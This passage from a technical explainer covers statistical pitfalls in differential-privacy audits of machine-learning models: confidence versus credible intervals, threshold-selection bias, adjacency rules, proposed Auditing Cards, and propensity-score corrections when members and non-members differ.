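These reductions overstate the bias because the valid methods are so cautious. In the running example with 1,000 runs, a calculation that combined the two errors properly and used the full 5% would average about μ = 0.90, or ε ≈ 3.9, which is higher than the 3.7 from picking the best of three thresholds. The searched bound no longer has its stated confidence level, though it is not always too large.

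Dorseuil and colleagues measured the fourfold rate of excessive bounds in the Gaussian simulation, although their abstract presents it as a finding about the earlier audits. They did not measure it for the trained models, where the true privacy loss is unknown.

They recommend K-fold selection as a default, since no method was best in every audit. The auditor should choose the method before looking at the scores, because running every method and reporting the highest bound is another search with no correction for multiple comparisons.

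### Three ways to state the uncertainty

Clopper-Pearson limits are computed separately for each error rate. They are valid for any number of runs, and they work for all four definitions because each definition bounds one error rate in terms of the other.

A Katz-log interval instead bounds the ratio of two probabilities. Suppose an event occurs x₁ times on one dataset and x₂ times on the other, with observed rates p₁ and p₂. The lower limit on the logarithm of the ratio is

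ln(p₁/p₂) - z √((1 - p₁)/x₁ + (1 - p₂)/x₂)

where z = 1.645 for 95% confidence. For the Laplace mechanism with ε = 1, the event "output ≥ 1" and 1,000 runs on each dataset, this gives 0.88, compared with 0.80 from Clopper-Pearson limits. The interval is a large-sample approximation, and it fails when either count is zero.

An audit of pure DP uses the logarithm of this ratio directly. Under approximate DP, the auditor must first subtract δ from p₁, so the ratio is no longer between two observed proportions. Nasr and colleagues note that nobody has shown the interval to be valid in that case, and that Lu and colleagues, who introduced it to the auditing of private training, set δ to zero. The subtraction has little effect for common events but can change the result substantially in the tail. In the running example, outputs above 5.3 are about 147 times as likely with the record as without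 it. Without the subtraction, the logarithm of a lower limit on this ratio would approach 5.0 with enough runs, which is above the mechanism's true ε of 4.377 at δ = 10^-5.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use Bayesian credible intervals, which they compute by starting from a prior distribution for the two error rates and updating it with the observed counts. The lower end of the interval is the largest ε whose privacy region contains at most 2.5% of the resulting probability. A credible interval describes how plausible different error rates are given the prior and the counts, whereas a confidence interval limits how often the procedure fails over repeated audits, whatever the true error rates are. Nasr and colleagues point out that the calculation needs a numerical approximation, whose effect on the validity of the bound is unclear.

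Credible intervals can handle δ above zero, and Nasr and colleagues extended them to f-DP. They compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with an attacker who saw every step:

| Definition and interval | Proved ε = 4 | Proved ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-DP, Clopper-Pearson | 1.37 | 3.63 |
| (ε, δ)-DP, credible interval | 2.65 | 5.07 |
| f-DP, Clopper-Pearson | 3.40 | 5.80 |
| f-DP, credible interval | 3.73 | 7.09 |
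| Pure DP, Katz-log | 1.65 | 4.17 |

Changing the definition raised the bound more than changing the interval did. All these figures use thresholds chosen on the same observations. The last row bounds a different quantity, since the pure-DP ε of Gaussian noise is infinite.

A higher credible bound isn't necessarily due to the prior. In the running example with 1,000 runs and the midpoint threshold, the credible interval would typically start at about μ = 0.88, or ε ≈ 3.8. Most of the difference from the Clopper-Pearson bound of ε ≈ 3.5 comes from considering the two errors together.

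### Why an interval for one point doesn't cover a curve

An auditor can calculate Clopper-Pearson limits at every threshold and join them into a curve. Each limit is valid at its own threshold, but the chance that at least one fails is much higher than 5%, so the curve looks more precise than it should. With 1,000 runs and an observed false positive rate of 1%, the upper limit at a single threshold is 1.8%. A Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin, which covers all thresholds at once, raises it to 5.3%.

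The Gaussian assumption removes this difficulty because a bound on μ at one valid threshold determines the whole limiting curve. Without independent support for that assumption, the auditor must either compute a confidence band for the whole curve or report only the tested point.

### Stating the definition and the adjacency rule

Annamalai and colleagues name five papers that do not clearly state their adjacency rule. They also name five, including one of the same papers, that report (ε, δ) results but audit f-DP or μ-Gaussian DP. Switching definitions without saying so can change the reported number more than any choice of interval. In the running example, the same error rates from the midpoint attack give ε = 0.81 with one formula and 4.377 with the other.

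A lower bound should be compared with the ε proved for the same adjacency relation. For a noisy sum of values between -1 and 1 with σ = 1, the proved ε is 4.377 for removal and 10.0 for replacement. An audit that certifies ε ≥ 3.5 by adding and removing a canary reaches 80% of the removal value. A reader who compared it with the replacement value would get 35% and think the audit was weak.

Cebere and colleagues recommend that software libraries record the adjacency rule in the code that tracks the privacy budget. Google's accounting library already requires users to select one.

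For published audits, Annamalai and colleagues propose an "Auditing Card", similar to the model cards that accompany machine-learning models. It would appear in a paper's appendix or code repository and state the guarantee, the adjacency rule, the sub-sampling scheme, the threat model and the confidence interval. A card for the running example could look like this, with three further rows for details that also affect the result:

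| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee audited | μ-Gaussian DP |
| Adjacency | Add or remove one record |
| Sub-sampling | None |
| Threat model | The attacker chooses the record and sees the noisy answer |
| Confidence interval | Clopper-Pearson, 95% overall |
| Threshold | 0.5, fixed in advance |
| Runs | 1,000 on each dataset |
| Result | μ ≥ 0.83; ε ≥ 3.5 at δ = 10^-5 if the curve is Gaussian |

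Annamalai and colleagues also advise auditors to compare the measured μ directly with the proved μ where possible, which avoids an arbitrary choice of δ.

### When nobody randomized the training data

All the intervals above assume that the auditor controlled which canaries went into the data. An outsider who receives a finished model may have only records known to be in its training set (members) and records known to be outside it (non-members). If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by their vocabulary. An ordinary one-run audit would report a privacy loss even for a model whose outputs did not depend on its training data.

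*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* corrects for this with a propensity score, the probability that a record is a member given its content alone. For example, if a record's score is 0.8, its content already gives odds of four to one that it is a member. The paper offers two corrections:

- **A global correction** subtracts the largest such advantage from the audited ε. If all scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, it subtracts ln 4, or about 1.39.
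- **A pointwise correction** randomly discards some correct guesses. In its f-DP version, it always keeps a correct guess about a record with a score of 0.5, but keeps only a quarter of those at 0.8 and about 1% of those at 0.99.

Both corrections assume that the membership labels are right and that the records and their labels are independent draws from one population. Members and non-members must also overlap in content, because if content alone reveals membership, no method can separate the model's leakage from the difference between the groups. The estimated propensity scores must either be exact or overstate how predictable membership is from content.

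The last condition is the hardest to meet. The auditor estimates the scores by training a classifier on separate records, and repeats this on resampled data to allow for estimation error. The resulting confidence level is only approximate, even for large samples, and depends on conditions that the auditor can't verify in practice. A critic can refute a set of scores by predicting membership from content better than the scores allow, but scores that pass this test may still be wrong.

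The correction can be large. In one test, the language model GPT-2-small was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and the non-members were synthetic passages from a similar model. After 150 epochs, the uncorrected audit gave μ ≥ 1.86, while the corrected bounds ranged from 0.67 to 0.76 across six ways of estimating the propensity score. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because the classifiers worked from a fixed numerical summary of each passage. They could all miss a difference that the summary left out but the attack on the model detected.

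Another test used Enron emails as members and emails from a spam collection as non-members. Classifiers separated the two almost perfectly by content, and the corrected bound fell to zero.

Even an official test set may not be a fair source of non-members. For iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, classifiers could often distinguish the training images from a test set described as coming from the same distribution. The collection also contains near-identical consecutive frames. If one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the model may respond to both as it would to training images, and the audit can miss memorization.
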